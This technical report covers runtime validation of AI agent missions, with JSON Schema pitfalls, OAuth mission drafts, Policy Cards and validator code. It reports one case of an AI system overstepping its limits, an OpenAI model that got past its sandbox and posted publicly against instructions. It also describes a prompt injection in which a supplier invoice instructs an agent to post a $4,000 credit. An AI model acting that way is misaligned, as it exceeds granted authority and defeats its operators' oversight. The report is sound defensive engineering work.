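# Runtime Validation of AI Agent Missions: Schemas, Validators and Their Tests

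## Missions, authority and the points where they are checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop to pursue a task. On each turn, the model reads what has happened so far and produces either text for a person or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. For example, it might request "post adjustment" with an invoice number and an amount of $320. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model for the next turn. The model acts on the outside world only through tool calls, so they are a natural place for a check.

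Runtime validation checks an agent's task and tool calls with software outside the model. A *mission* is a bounded task that someone has given an agent, together with the authority to carry it out. *Authority* is the set of actions on resources that the mission permits, with their limits. The *mission document* is a machine-readable record of the goal, the permitted resources and actions, the limits, and the expiry date. A *schema* formally describes which documents are well formed, and a *validator* is software that accepts or rejects a document or a tool call by fixed rules.

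For example, a finance controller might want an agent to compare each third-quarter invoice with the ledger and correct small discrepancies. The agent may read invoices issued from July to September and post accounting adjustments under $500. Larger adjustments require a person. This example, the invoice mission, is simple enough that most of what can go wrong is easy to see.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the path

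If the controller writes the $500 limit only into the prompt, the text that the model receives with its task, the model will probably stay within it most of the time. But the model also receives the results of earlier tool calls and the text of the invoices, and a supplier's invoice may contain an instruction to post a credit of $4,000 (an attack known as prompt injection). If the model follows that instruction, nothing between the model and the ledger stops the posting.

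An *enforcement point* is a place in the software path where a tool call stops until a validator decides whether to allow it. Code at that point compares the requested 4,000 with the limit of 500 and refuses the call. The result is the same whether the model misread the limit, was deceived by the text on the invoice or made a plan of its own.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed a public benchmark's conflicting directions, got past its sandbox and opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it in limited form.

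A limit enforced outside the prompt doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it works only if the check is correct and there is no other route to the same result. For example, if the agent's machine also holds a database password that lets a script write straight to the ledger, the script can bypass a validator on the "post adjustment" function.

### Three questions behind the word "validated"

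When a team reports that it validates its agents' missions, it may have answered any of three separate questions.

A validator checks whether the mission document is well formed by comparing it with the schema. A document fails if it has no expiry date or gives the limit as "about five hundred". The check needs only the document and the schema.

One check is whether the mission document fits inside the declared ceiling, which is the widest authority that an organisation allows, or that a parent mission allows when one agent hands part of its work to another. For example, if the finance department lets no agent post more than $1,000 at a time, a mission document with a limit of $5,000 should not come into force, even if it is well formed. To check this, the validator needs the ceiling in machine-readable form and a rule for comparing the document with it.

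Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the validator must check that call, with its actual arguments, against the mission in force.

*Document checks* test whether the mission document has the right form and whether it fits within the ceiling. They can run before the agent has done anything. An *action check* tests a call. Each check can pass or fail regardless of the others, as a few invented cases show, all with a ceiling of $1,000.

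| Limit in the mission document | Proposed adjustment | Well formed? | Inside the ceiling? | Call fits the document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $320 | yes | yes | yes |
| "about five hundred" | $320 | no | no answer possible | no answer possible |
| $5,000 | $3,200 | yes | no | yes |
| $500 | $740 | yes | yes | no |

The action check passes the $3,200 adjustment, correctly by its own rules, because the document permits postings up to $5,000. If nobody has compared that document with the department's ceiling, the enforcement point will allow postings that the department forbids. With the $740 adjustment, the document is in order but the agent asks for too much. A schema alone will catch neither problem.

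### A written model of a mission

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) is the most detailed written model of a mission for the purposes of this report. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets an application act on a user's behalf without the user's password, using short-lived digital passes called tokens. Under that standard, every token an agent holds may be valid and every request within its scope, but nothing checks whether the agent is pursuing the task the user approved. McGuinness proposes keeping a durable record of the approved task, from which the agent's tokens derive their authority. The running example is the invoice mission: "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500."

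McGuinness's document is an individual Internet-Draft, dated 6 July 2026 and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. A copy stored on 29 August was still version 00, and no later version had turned up by early October. Its intended status is "Standards Track", but the IETF has not made it a standard, and under its boilerplate, people may cite such drafts only as "work in progress". It expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

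The mission draft is also one of many on agents and delegation. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group on 1 June that he had asked the AI model Claude to find drafts on these subjects, and that there were 32 from the previous six months. A chair replied that the group's existing documents had priority and that new drafts would need to show interest on the mailing list and people willing to deploy them. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were using different names for the same thing. The mission draft came out five weeks later. The IETF (2026) lists no slides with the mission draft in their title for the group's sessions of 23 and 24 July, though that is weak evidence about how much attention it has had.

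*AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), an April draft for a separate authorization protocol called AAuth, describes a competing model. The agent proposes what it intends to do, a "Mission Authority" approves and enriches the proposal, and every later authorization takes the mission into account. Both designs share the sequence of proposal, approval and bounded work, which is likely to outlast the details of either. Both drafts carefully describe the parts a working system would need, but neither provides evidence of how often such checks succeed in practice.

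### From a sentence to a tool call

The controller types the request in plain language. Software, quite possibly another language model, turns it into a structured proposal, which McGuinness calls a Mission Intent. The design can leave the method of conversion out of scope, and does, because its other parts treat the proposal as untrusted input. At this stage the agent has no authority.

The proposal goes to the authorization server, the component that issues tokens in OAuth and the first one on this path that the design trusts. The server refuses a proposal that it cannot parse or that contains an unknown field at the top level. Otherwise, it works out the concrete authority that the task needs, applying the ceiling and the organisation's own policy. McGuinness assigns one error code to a malformed proposal and another to a well-formed one from which the server can derive no acceptable authority.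 The software that submitted the proposal can then tell a formatting mistake from a request for too much authority.

For the invoice mission, the derived authority in the draft has two entries, one letting the agent read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September and the other letting it write journal entries up to 500.00 US dollars. The controller wrote "under $500", but a ceiling of 500.00, read in the ordinary way, allows an adjustment of exactly $500. No later check will catch this kind of error, because every later check works from the derived authority rather than the controller's sentence. Two authorization servers may also derive different authority from the same proposal, which McGuinness accepts as a matter of local policy. A server that only trims a list of permissions already in the proposal must reach the same result each time under the same version of its policy. A server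 that generates the permissions from free text, perhaps with a model's help, is not guaranteed to do so.

The approver, here the controller or a manager, is the one person accountable for the mission. McGuinness's rules require the server to show the approver the derived authority in terms a human can follow, and to keep it visually distinct from any text that came with the proposal. An approval screen that shows only the goal does not conform. The check therefore depends on the approver, who is a trusted component like the server and can fail by clicking "approve" without reading.

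Once approved, the mission takes effect. The server records it and seals the record with cryptographic hashes. While the mission remains active, the server issues tokens that carry all or part of the approved authority. A later change is a *narrowing* if it lets the agent do nothing new, and an *expansion* if it permits at least one new action. In this design, an expansion requires a fresh approval. The agent's plan, including any division of work among sub-agents, adds no authority, and neither does text that the agent reads. McGuinness assumes that such text can hijack the model and does not try to make the model immune. The design tries to ensure that a hijacked agent still has only the authority of the invoice mission.

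The agent now asks to post a $740 adjustment. The call goes with its token to the accounting system, where the action check belongs. An accounting system that reads the detailed authority in the token must permit only the listed actions within their limits, and must refuse if there is a limit it cannot enforce. Many existing systems, however, read only OAuth "scopes", short labels for broad kinds of access. A scope can indicate that the agent may write journal entries, but not for what amount. On such a system the $740 adjustment goes through, even though the schema check, the ceiling check and the approval all worked correctly. Because no component enforces the limit the controller consented to, McGuinness recommends that the server make clear to approvers which limits their deployment applies.

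The draft governs how tokens are issued and explicitly leaves a separate runtime layer to evaluate each consequential action against the mission. An organisation that adopted only the draft would check documents in some depth, but its check on actions would be only as good as the system that receives the call.

### Failures without an attacker

A security engineer examines this path for ways that an agent, or someone who has hijacked it, could do something forbidden. A reliability engineer asks whether the invoices get reconciled, and so also counts wrongful refusals, outages and configuration mistakes as failures.

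In the draft's examples, the proposal for the invoice mission lets the server issue tokens at most 200 times, and each token lasts 300 seconds. An agent that works continuously and renews its token whenever the old one expires will reach the cap after 60,000 seconds, a little under 17 hours. The example mission runs from 15 October to 31 December. Both the cap and the token lifetime look sensible separately, and either would pass a schema check, but together they could stop an eleven-week mission on its first full day of work, even without an attack.

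A sound rule can also cause wrongful refusals. A validator *fails closed* if it refuses a call when it cannot reach a decision, and *fails open* if it permits the call. McGuinness requires the receiving system to fail closed on any limit it cannot interpret, since ignoring the limit would quietly widen the agent's authority. But if the finance team adds a new kind of limit to its missions a week before the accounting system can interpret it, every call under those missions will fail that week, including the harmless ones. In the draft, McGuinness anticipates this and advises that the server issue only limits the receiving system is known to support, so somebody has to keep track of what each system supports. Large laboratories also have to deal with overcautious safeguards. OpenAI, for example, reports that it has kept tuning its new ones to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

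In McGuinness's basic design, the accounting system decides from the token alone and does not call the authorization server. If that server goes down, an agent with a fresh token can continue for up to five minutes, on the example figures, before it needs a new one. However, a token already issued also stays valid until it expires, even if the controller cancels the mission. Checking the mission's state with the server on every call would close that gap, but every adjustment would then depend on the server being up.

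## Writing a mission as a schema

A validator can check whether a mission document is well formed only after someone has defined "well formed" in a schema. The schema for the invoice mission takes about twenty lines and is easy to read. Missing rules are harder to see, because the usual schema language allows anything the schema doesn't forbid.

That language is JSON Schema. JSON is a plain-text format for data, in which a document is normally a set of named values between braces. A schema is itself a JSON document, made up of instructions called keywords. The examples below use version 2020-12. *JSON Schema* (Wright, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) sets out how keywords behave in general, and *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines most of the keywords that test values. The language is still changing, and the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) reached a new draft in August,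 so some details may not apply to later versions.

### A schema for the invoice mission

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["goal", "host", "actions", "issued_from",
               "issued_to", "adjust_below_usd", "expires"],
  "properties": {
    "goal":    { "type": "string", "maxLength": 4096 },
    "host":    { "type": "string",
                 "pattern": "^[a-z0-9-]+\\.example\\.com$" },
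    "actions": { "type": "array", "minItems": 1,
                 "items": { "enum": ["invoices.read", "adjustments.post"] } },
    "issued_from": { "type": "string",
                     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
    "issued_to":   { "type": "string",
                     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
    "adjust_below_usd": { "type": "number",
                          "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000 },
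    "expires":     { "type": "string",
                     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A schema in real use should also start with a `$schema` line that names the version of JSON Schema it uses. Wright and colleagues specify that if this line is missing, the behaviour depends on the validator.

The keyword `type` restricts a value to one kind, such as an object (a set of named values), an array (a list), a string or a number. `properties` holds a smaller schema for each named field, and `required` lists the fields that must be present. `enum` lists the permitted values. Here `enum` sits inside `items`, so it applies to every element of the list. `minItems` here rules out an empty list.

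`pattern` tests a string against a regular expression, a compact notation for describing the shape of text. `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text, `[0-9]{4}` for four digits, and `\.` for a literal dot. JSON also uses the backslash as an escape character, so the schema's author has to type it twice.

`maximum` is inclusive, so it accepts 10,000 itself, while `exclusiveMinimum` rejects zero and anything below it. A schema can also use `exclusiveMaximum`, which rejects the bound itself. When `additionalProperties` is set to false, a validator rejects any field not listed in `properties`.

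The numeric bounds apply to the limit written in the document, not to the adjustments the agent later posts. The upper bound of 10,000 guards against slips, such as entering the limit in cents, and is deliberately higher than any department's ceiling. A limit of $5,000 therefore passes schema validation, and the ceiling check has to catch it. An organisation could write the finance department's ceiling of 1,000 into the schema instead, but it would then need a schema for each department and a new schema whenever a ceiling changed.

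This document passes:

```json
{
  "goal": "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500.",
  "host": "erp.example.com",
  "actions": ["invoices.read", "adjustments.post"],
  "issued_from": "2026-07-01",
  "issued_to": "2026-09-30",
  "adjust_below_usd": 500,
  "expires": "2026-12-31"
}
```

Each of the following changes, made on its own, causes it to fail.

| Change to the document | Keyword that rejects it | Reason |
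|---|---|---|
| Remove `expires` | `required` | A listed field is missing |
| Set `adjust_below_usd` to "about five hundred" | `type` | The value is a string |
| Set `adjust_below_usd` to 50000 | `maximum` | The author wrote cents instead of dollars |
| Set `adjust_below_usd` to 0 | `exclusiveMinimum` | The value must be greater than 0 |
| Add "invoices.delete" to `actions` | `enum` | The action isn't on the list |
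| Set `host` to "erp.example.com.attacker.net" | `pattern` | The text goes on after "example.com" |
| Add a field `approved_by` | `additionalProperties` | `properties` doesn't name the field |

Some wrong documents still pass. An expiry date of "2026-02-31" has the right number of digits, so the pattern accepts it. A validator will also accept a start date later than the end date, since no keyword in this schema compares two fields. The schema also can't detect a conflict between a free-text goal of "under $50" and a typed field of 500. The agent may well read the goal, but an enforcement point will compare amounts with the 500.

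### Defaults that make a schema weaker than it looks

Wright and colleagues write that a document "can only fail an assertion that is present in the schema". If a rule is left out, or written so that it never applies, the schema still loads without an error message and good documents still pass, so everything appears to work. In each pair of lines below, the first is a complete schema and the second is a value tested against it.

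Unknown fields are allowed unless the author closes the object:

```
schema:  {"properties": {"supplier": {"type": "string"}}}
passes:  {"suplier": "Acme"}
```

Suppose the controller wanted to limit the mission to one supplier but misspelt the field as `suplier`. The validator accepts it as an extra field. The enforcement point then finds no `supplier` field and applies no supplier limit, so the typo gives the agent more authority than the controller intended. If the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, the same document fails validation before the mission starts.

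Closing the object doesn't help if the field is simply absent, because `properties` only describes a field that is there. A field is optional until `required` lists it:

```
schema:  {"properties": {"adjust_below_usd": {"type": "number", "default": 500}}}
passes:  {}
```

The `default` here is especially misleading. It is only an annotation, a note that a validator may pass on to other software. A mission without a limit stays unlimited unless someone has written code to fill in the 500.

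A misspelt keyword has the same fate as a note:

```
schema:  {"type": "number", "maximun": 10000}
passes:  50000
```

Wright and colleagues advise validators to treat unknown keywords as annotations, so that people can extend the language. As a result, a misspelled keyword such as `maximun` is legal in a schema but limits nothing. They also allow people to catch such errors by checking the schema itself against a stricter schema (a meta-schema) that forbids unfamiliar keywords, at least during development. A simpler precaution is to keep a document that should fail for each rule, like those in the table above, and check that the validator rejects it.

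Patterns cause trouble for a different reason. Many programmers expect a pattern to describe the whole string, but it needs to match only some part of it:

```
schema:  {"type": "string", "pattern": "example\\.com"}
passes:  "example.com.attacker.net"
```

The hostile name passes because it contains "example.com", and "notexample.com" passes for the same reason. Wright and colleagues forbid validators to assume that a pattern is anchored, and give the example of the pattern "es", which matches "expression". A test case in the source repository of the Go programming language likewise requires the pattern `a+` to accept "xxaayy".

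The pattern therefore needs both anchors, in the right place. The pattern `^erp\\.example\\.com|mail\\.example\\.com$` accepts more than the two hosts it names. The bar separates two complete alternatives, and the first has no end anchor, so "erp.example.com.attacker.net" still gets through. Putting parentheses around the alternatives, with the anchors outside, fixes this. An unescaped dot matches any character, so `^erp.example.com$` also accepts "erp-example.com", a name that a stranger could register.

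The keyword `format` looks like the proper tool for dates. In most validators' default state it tests nothing:

```
schema:  {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
passes:  "end of the quarter"
```

Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format testing off by default. Even when it is turned on, a validator may accept every value for some or all formats. In an optional stricter mode, a validator must either test all the defined formats or refuse to process the schema, but few schema authors can count on having this mode. The editors recommend treating `format` as information and testing the meaning of the value in the application. The invoice schema therefore uses patterns for its dates, but these patterns accept the 31st of February, so the application still has to check that each date exists.

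Numeric bounds have a similar blind spot, and with money it is an easy one to hit:

```
schema:  {"exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000}
passes:  "50000"
```

The quotation marks make the value a string, and `maximum` applies only to numbers. Most keywords likewise accept any value of a type they don't cover. *Master JSON Schema's Subtleties*, an article in the newsletter API Design Matters, gives a schema that describes numeric fields x, y and z but doesn't set `type` for the whole document. That schema accepts a bare number, `null`, `false` and the string "Can you believe I'm valid, too?".

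Adding `"type": "number"` fixes the example above, but some designs store money as strings on purpose. McGuinness's mission draft uses strings such as "500.00" so that the hashes over the record don't depend on how exactly a program can represent a number. JSON Schema treats numbers as decimals of any length, while many programming languages would round 499.999999999999999999 to 500, so two validators could give different results when checking whether it is below 500. If an amount is a string, the schema's author has to limit the text instead. The pattern `^[0-9]{1,4}\\.[0-9]{2}$` accepts "500.00" and rejects "50000.00" and "-500.00". It also rejects "500", which McGuinness counts as the same amount as "500.00", so whoever writes the documents needs to know that the two decimal places are required.

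So far the defaults have all made a schema too permissive. When an author combines schemas, the first symptom is usually the reverse. Say that the organisation keeps the fields common to all missions in one schema, and that the invoice schema includes it through `allOf`, which requires a document to satisfy every schema in a list:

```
schema:  {"allOf": [{"properties": {"goal": {"type": "string"}}}], "additionalProperties": false}
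fails:   {"goal": "Reconcile Q3 invoices."}
```

The document fails because `additionalProperties` allows only the fields named beside it in the same schema object. `goal` is defined inside `allOf`, so it counts as an additional field and is rejected. Because the schema rejects every mission, a developer in a hurry will probably delete `additionalProperties`, and the schema will then accept any extra field, including the misspelled `suplier`.

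The right fix is `unevaluatedProperties`, which takes account of fields that the combined schemas have already accepted. JSON Schema added it in version 2019-09, so a validator built for an earlier version ignores it as an unknown keyword. A schema moved to such a validator will again allow undeclared fields, without any warning.

Closing an object also leaves the objects inside it open:

```
schema:  {"properties": {"limit": {"properties": {"usd": {"type": "number"}}}}, "additionalProperties": false}
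passes:  {"limit": {"usd": 500, "waived": true}}
```

Each level needs its own rule. The invoice schema avoids the problem by having no nested objects, which is one reason to keep a mission document flat where possible.

No keyword can deal with a document that gives the same field twice:

```
schema:  {"properties": {"adjust_below_usd": {"type": "number", "maximum": 1000}}}
unclear: {"adjust_below_usd": 500, "adjust_below_usd": 5000}
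```

Wright and colleagues leave the behaviour undefined when a JSON object contains duplicate names. The program that reads the JSON text may keep the first value, keep the last or report an error before the schema is applied. If a mission gives the same limit as both 500 and 5,000, and the validator keeps 500 while the enforcement point keeps 5,000, the enforced limit is ten times what the validator approved, even though both components worked as built. McGuinness requires the authorization server to reject duplicate names before it computes its hashes, and any mission validator ought to reject them when it first reads the text.

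### How two published designs divide fields from prose

A mission designer must decide whether to give each limit a typed field or leave it as prose. Two published designs make this choice differently.

McGuinness defines the Mission Intent, the proposal that reaches the authorization server, in prose rather than as a JSON Schema. Its required members are a goal of at most 4,096 characters, a list of target resources and an expiry time. The optional members include `constraints`, a list of sentences for people to read, and `controls`, an object for machine-readable bounds. For the invoice mission, `constraints` holds "Read only invoices issued in 2026-Q3." and "Post journal entries under $500." The draft defines only two bounds under `controls`: the strength of authentication that the approver must use and a cap on how many times the server may issue tokens.

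Neither has anything to do with dollars or dates, so the $500 in the example proposal exists only as English text. A schema for the Mission Intent could require `constraints` to be a list of strings, but it would accept "Post whatever seems right." as well as the original. A client can propose a typed limit in another optional member, `proposed_authority`, which the example doesn't use. When a client does use it, the server must stay within what the client proposed.

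The top level of the schema is closed, which means that it rejects any field the schema doesn't define. This catches typing errors and keeps undefined fields out of both the content the approver reads and the hash that commits the server to it. It also stops a client from adding a field that only the server should produce, such as the hash of the approved authority. Extensions have to go under `controls`, where the top-level rule doesn't apply. A server therefore needs a separate rule for unknown fields under `controls` to catch errors such as a misspelt `max_derivations`.

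The typed limits appear in the authority that the server derives from the proposal. Each entry names one resource, lists the permitted actions and may carry `constraints`. Here `constraints` is an object of machine-readable bounds, whereas the earlier field of the same name is a list of sentences, so code and schemas for the draft should keep the two apart. McGuinness defines five bounds for general use: a maximum amount, an earliest and a latest issue date for the resource, a tenant (one customer's share of a common system) and a domain for recipients. Organisations may add their own.

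Leaving that list open is less risky than it sounds, because a receiving system that reads the detailed authority must fail closed on unrecognized bounds. If somebody writes `max_ammount`, the agent's postings stop until somebody corrects the name. People notice an outage, which makes it a better failure than the one in the open schema, where the misspelling `suplier` removed a limit.

The earlier mistakes are easy to repeat when turning the prose definitions into a schema. McGuinness gives the form of an action name as `[A-Za-z0-9_.:-]+`, which in context describes the whole name. Copied unchanged into `pattern`, the expression accepts "delete everything; ignore limits" because the text contains at least one permitted character. The expiry time is a string in a standard date format, and a schema that checks it only with `format` may accept "never".

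*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) does publish a JSON Schema (version 2020-12). A Policy Card sets the rules for a deployed agent in a particular setting, such as a bank's payment service, whereas a mission covers one task. Each card must have ten sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, a mapping to regulatory frameworks, and references. This schema, too, rejects top-level fields it doesn't define.

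The permissions are in the controls section, as action rules. Each rule has an identifier, a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, and all six are required. The effect must be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. A rule for the invoice mission might look like this:

```json
{ "id": "AR-INV-POST", "subject": "agent",
  "action": "post_adjustment", "resource": "ledger",
  "condition": "amount < 500", "effect": "allow" }
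```

A second rule, with the condition "amount >= 500" and the effect `require_escalation`, would send larger adjustments to a person, as the controller asked. The derived authority in the mission draft has no equivalent rule. It lists what the agent may do, and a larger adjustment is outside that authority until someone approves a wider mission.

In the abridged schema that Mavračić prints, the identifier has an anchored pattern and the effect has an `enum`, but the condition is only a string. The schema therefore accepts "amount < 500", but also "amount < 5OO" with two letter O's, or "amounts should be modest". One of Mavračić's banking rules puts its payment limit, "amount <= 2000", in such a string, so the schema cannot check the limit. Mavračić adds checks in code for relations between sections, but the meaning of a condition still depends on the software that parses it.

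A string is a reasonable choice for the banking rule, which combines the customer's identity check, a risk score, trust in the device, a sanctions check, the amount and whether the payee is new. A schema with a typed field for every such combination would be unwieldy and still incomplete. A `max_amount` field can express only one kind of limit, but a program can read it, check its form and compare it with another amount without parsing an expression language. Typed fields are enough for the invoice mission, which needs only two actions, two dates and an amount. A payments agent may well need expressions, in which case the validator should at least parse each one and reject any that fail to parse. Mavračić lists translation into existing policy languages, which come with parsers, as future work.

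| Limit | Mission Intent in the draft's example | Derived authority | Policy Card (abridged schema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an adjustment | sentence | typed: `max_amount` | text inside `condition` |
| Dates of the invoices | sentence | typed: earliest and latest issue date | text inside `condition` |
| Permitted actions | sentence | list of action names | one free string per rule |
| End of validity | typed, required | kept with the approved mission | typed, apparently optional |
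| Number of token issues | typed: `max_derivations` | no field | no field |
| When to ask a person | no field | no field | typed: `require_escalation` |

The table lists the end date as "apparently optional" because the abridged schema's required metadata includes the creation time but not an end date. A card can therefore have all ten sections and never expire.

Mavračić's evidence is a set of example cards for banking, medical triage and defence planning that pass the validator. The cards show that one structure can hold rules from quite different fields, but not whether an enforcement system would interpret the conditions as their writers intended.

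### From "under $500" to a ceiling of 500.00

Typed fields move the difficulty to the step where somebody, or some model, turns the sentence into the field. In the mission draft's own example, "under $500" turns into a ceiling that lets exactly $500 through:

```json
"max_amount": { "amount": "500.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

McGuinness defines `max_amount` as a "per-action ceiling", and in the worked example the accounting system permits postings "up to" that figure. On the ordinary reading, the field behaves like JSON Schema's `maximum`, but the sentence requires `exclusiveMaximum`.

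The one-cent difference is unimportant for most invoices, but it matters when an amount is exactly at the threshold. If adjustments of $500 and over need a second signature, the rule was meant to cover an adjustment of exactly $500, and round amounts like this are common in credits and discounts.

The sign of an adjustment could matter much more. Accounting systems often record a credit as a negative number, but the definition of `max_amount` specifies only a currency and a decimal comparison and doesn't mention negative amounts. Read literally, it would allow a $4,000 credit requested in a hostile invoice, because -4,000 is below 500. The field `adjust_below_usd` in the invoice schema has the same weakness, because its bounds apply to the limit and not to the amount posted. The action check has to compare the absolute value of the adjustment with the limit, and the field's documentation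 should include this requirement.

The derived authority also loses part of the date limit. The window from July to September applies only to reading invoices, and the entry for writing journal entries limits only the amount. A $320 adjustment to an invoice from May is therefore within the agent's authority, although the controller asked for third-quarter invoices. One of the proposal's success criteria is "Each posted adjustment references a source invoice," but McGuinness bars servers from using such criteria to set or restrict authority.

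The exact-$500 error has several possible repairs, none of them perfect. The server could derive 499.99, which is right as long as the ledger works in whole cents. The organisation could define its own exclusive limit, with a name that makes the boundary obvious, but any receiving system that doesn't recognise the new name must refuse the calls. Or the approval screen could show "up to and including $500.00" instead of the controller's wording. The approver would then have a fair chance of spotting the difference before the mission takes effect, or of deciding that exactly $500 is fine.

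## Checks that need code beyond the schema

A mission document can pass the invoice schema even if its start date is later than its end date, its expiry date is 31 February, or it lists an action that the accounting system no longer offers. To catch the last error, a validator needs a current list of the accounting system's functions, which isn't in the document.

Ordinary code can check all of this. The Python function below runs after the schema check, so it can rely on the fields being present and having the right types.

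```python
from datetime import date

def check_mission(m, registered, today):
    start = date.fromisoformat(m["issued_from"])
    end = date.fromisoformat(m["issued_to"])
    expires = date.fromisoformat(m["expires"])
    problems = []
    if start > end:
        problems.append("dates_reversed")
    if expires < today:
        problems.append("expired")
    for action in m["actions"]:
        if action not in registered:
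            problems.append("not_registered: " + action)
    return problems
```

`fromisoformat` raises an error for 31 February, and the caller has to treat that error as a rejection. The comparison `expires < today` lets the agent keep working through the expiry date. If the controller meant the mission to end before that day begins, the code needs `<=`.

The caller supplies `today` and `registered`, so the function doesn't read the clock or contact the accounting system. The same inputs therefore always give the same result, and a tester can try any date or list of functions.

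### The mission validator in AWS Labs' orchestrator

AWS Labs, where Amazon's cloud division publishes open-source projects, built its mission validator on the same principle. The validator is part of the Global Capacity Orchestrator, whose engine runs a mission as a loop in which it proposes a step, executes it, observes the result, evaluates it against the operator's criteria and decides whether to continue. A language model can propose the next step, but the loop also works without one.

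AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/validation.py* (2026), a listing of the validator's source code from the build of 15 June, has a separate function for each part of a mission: the goal in plain language, the criteria for success, the caps on iterations and running time, the permitted tools, the timing of checkpoints and the proposed steps. None of these parts limits a tool's arguments. An operator could permit a tool that posts adjustments, but would have to enforce the $500 limit elsewhere.

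The functions are pure, meaning they read no files, clocks or settings and return new values instead of altering their inputs. The server, the command-line program and the code that reloads saved sessions all use them, so a mission has to meet the same rules however it arrives.

When a function rejects an input, it raises an error with a short code and a set of details. If the operator misspells a tool's name, the details look like this:

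```json
{ "field": "tool_allowlist",
  "tool_name": "post_adjustmnet",
  "reason": "tool_not_registered" }
```

A program can act on these fields without interpreting an English sentence. However, nearly every rejection has the same code, `validation_error`, and only `reason` distinguishes a misspelt tool name from an empty list. AWS Labs describes the code as stable but doesn't promise the same for the reasons, so a program that depends on the wording of a reason could break if somebody changes it.

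The function checks a tool's name by looking it up in the list of registered tools that the caller supplies. A name may be missing from the list because of a typing error or because an administrator has turned off the feature the tool belongs to. If the caller also supplies the names of the settings that control these features, the error includes the relevant one, so the operator doesn't look for a typing error that isn't there. A successful lookup establishes only that a tool with that name existed when the check ran.

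Operators can list the permitted tools or set `allow_all_tools`, but the validator rejects a mission that does both. If it silently chose one instead, an operator who listed two tools and left `allow_all_tools` on by mistake might get every tool on the server. JSON Schema can express this exclusion too, but a schema validator's error message is often harder to understand than one written for this check.

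The validator expands `allow_all_tools` to every tool except nine that control missions, such as `mission_start` and `mission_resume`, because a session that could call them might start or drive further sessions. It doesn't apply this exclusion to explicit lists. If an operator writes a list that includes `mission_start`, the validator checks that the tool is registered and accepts the list.

The missing exclusion may be deliberate, since somebody who types `mission_start` may well want it. According to AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/engine.py* (2026), when the engine has neither a model's proposal nor an earlier successful call to repeat, it calls the first tool on the mission's list with no arguments, so it would propose `mission_start` if the operator had put that first. The server, the command-line program or a later build could still block the call, so the validation function alone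 doesn't prove that the product allows it. An operator can find out by submitting an explicit list that includes `mission_start` and seeing whether the orchestrator refuses it.

Handwritten checks can also miss errors that a schema would catch. One type of success criterion counts successful calls to a tool, with an optional field `min_count` that defaults to 1. Suppose the operator wants 20 successful postings but misspells the field as `min_cuont`. The function doesn't check for unknown fields, so it accepts the criterion, and a single posting satisfies it. A schema with `additionalProperties` set to false would reject the misspelling. Python also treats `true` as the integer 1, so AWS Labs had to add explicit tests to stop `true` from passing as a count. JSON Schema's `integer` type rejects `true` without an extra test.

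Some relations between fields also remain unchecked. The function that checks the criteria receives only the criteria, so it can't tell whether the mission permits the tool named in a criterion. A mission could therefore wait for a successful call to a tool that it doesn't permit. The caller has both the criteria and the list of permitted tools, and could compare them in a line or two of code.

### Expressions that are well formed but wrong

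An operator can also write a success criterion as a small Python expression, such as one that tests whether the number of unmatched invoices is zero. AWS Labs' *Coverage for mcp/mission/predicate.py* (2026) treats such expressions as untrusted input. The code parses each one when the session starts and accepts only constructs on a short list, so an expression can't run arbitrary Python. If the operator forgets a bracket, they get an error with the line and column before the agent does any work. The validator keeps the parsed form for later evaluations.

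Parsing alone doesn't catch a misspelt name, because `unmatchd == 0` is as grammatical as `unmatched == 0` and a parser can't determine which name the data will contain.

The Policy Cards schema accepts any string as a rule's condition, so even the grammar may go unchecked. Mavračić adds lint rules, which are code checks for inconsistent or incomplete cards. They require that a card's end date be no earlier than its start date and that the system keep its logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. A card also needs at least one failure condition that triggers automatically and at least one reference in each category of regulatory framework. The evidence fields listed under monitoring must match those that the card's rules and obligations refer to.

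None of the lint rules Mavračić describes parses a condition, so a banking rule meant to deny a payment when `sanctions_hit == true` would still pass if its author misspelled the field as `sanctons_hit`. If the software that evaluates the card treats a missing field as false, this part of the rule will never apply, and a payment to a sanctioned recipient may not be denied.

The validator for Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules, catches this kind of mistake by checking each rule against a schema. Cedar's schema declares the types of users and resources, the attributes they have, and the data that comes with each action. Suppose it declares that a request to post an adjustment includes a whole number called `amountCents`. The author of the following rule has misspelt it:

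```
permit (principal, action == Action::"postAdjustment", resource)
when { context.amountCnets < 50000 };
```

A Cedar rule can be grammatical and still cause a validation error because it uses an attribute that the schema doesn't define. The validator also reports type errors. In an example from Cedar's documentation, a rule tests whether an employee's name is greater than 3, which is an error because the operator only works on numbers. The same rule tests whether a numeric job level equals a piece of text. That comparison is legal but always false, so the validator issues a warning. The validator also requires a rule to test whether an optional attribute is present before using it.

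If nobody runs the validator, the misspelling causes an error each time Cedar evaluates the rule, and Cedar skips rules that cause errors. When no other rule permits the posting, Cedar denies it, so the agent can't do its job but does no harm. The same misspelling in a `forbid` rule is more dangerous because Cedar skips the prohibition, and a broader `permit` rule can allow the large adjustment.

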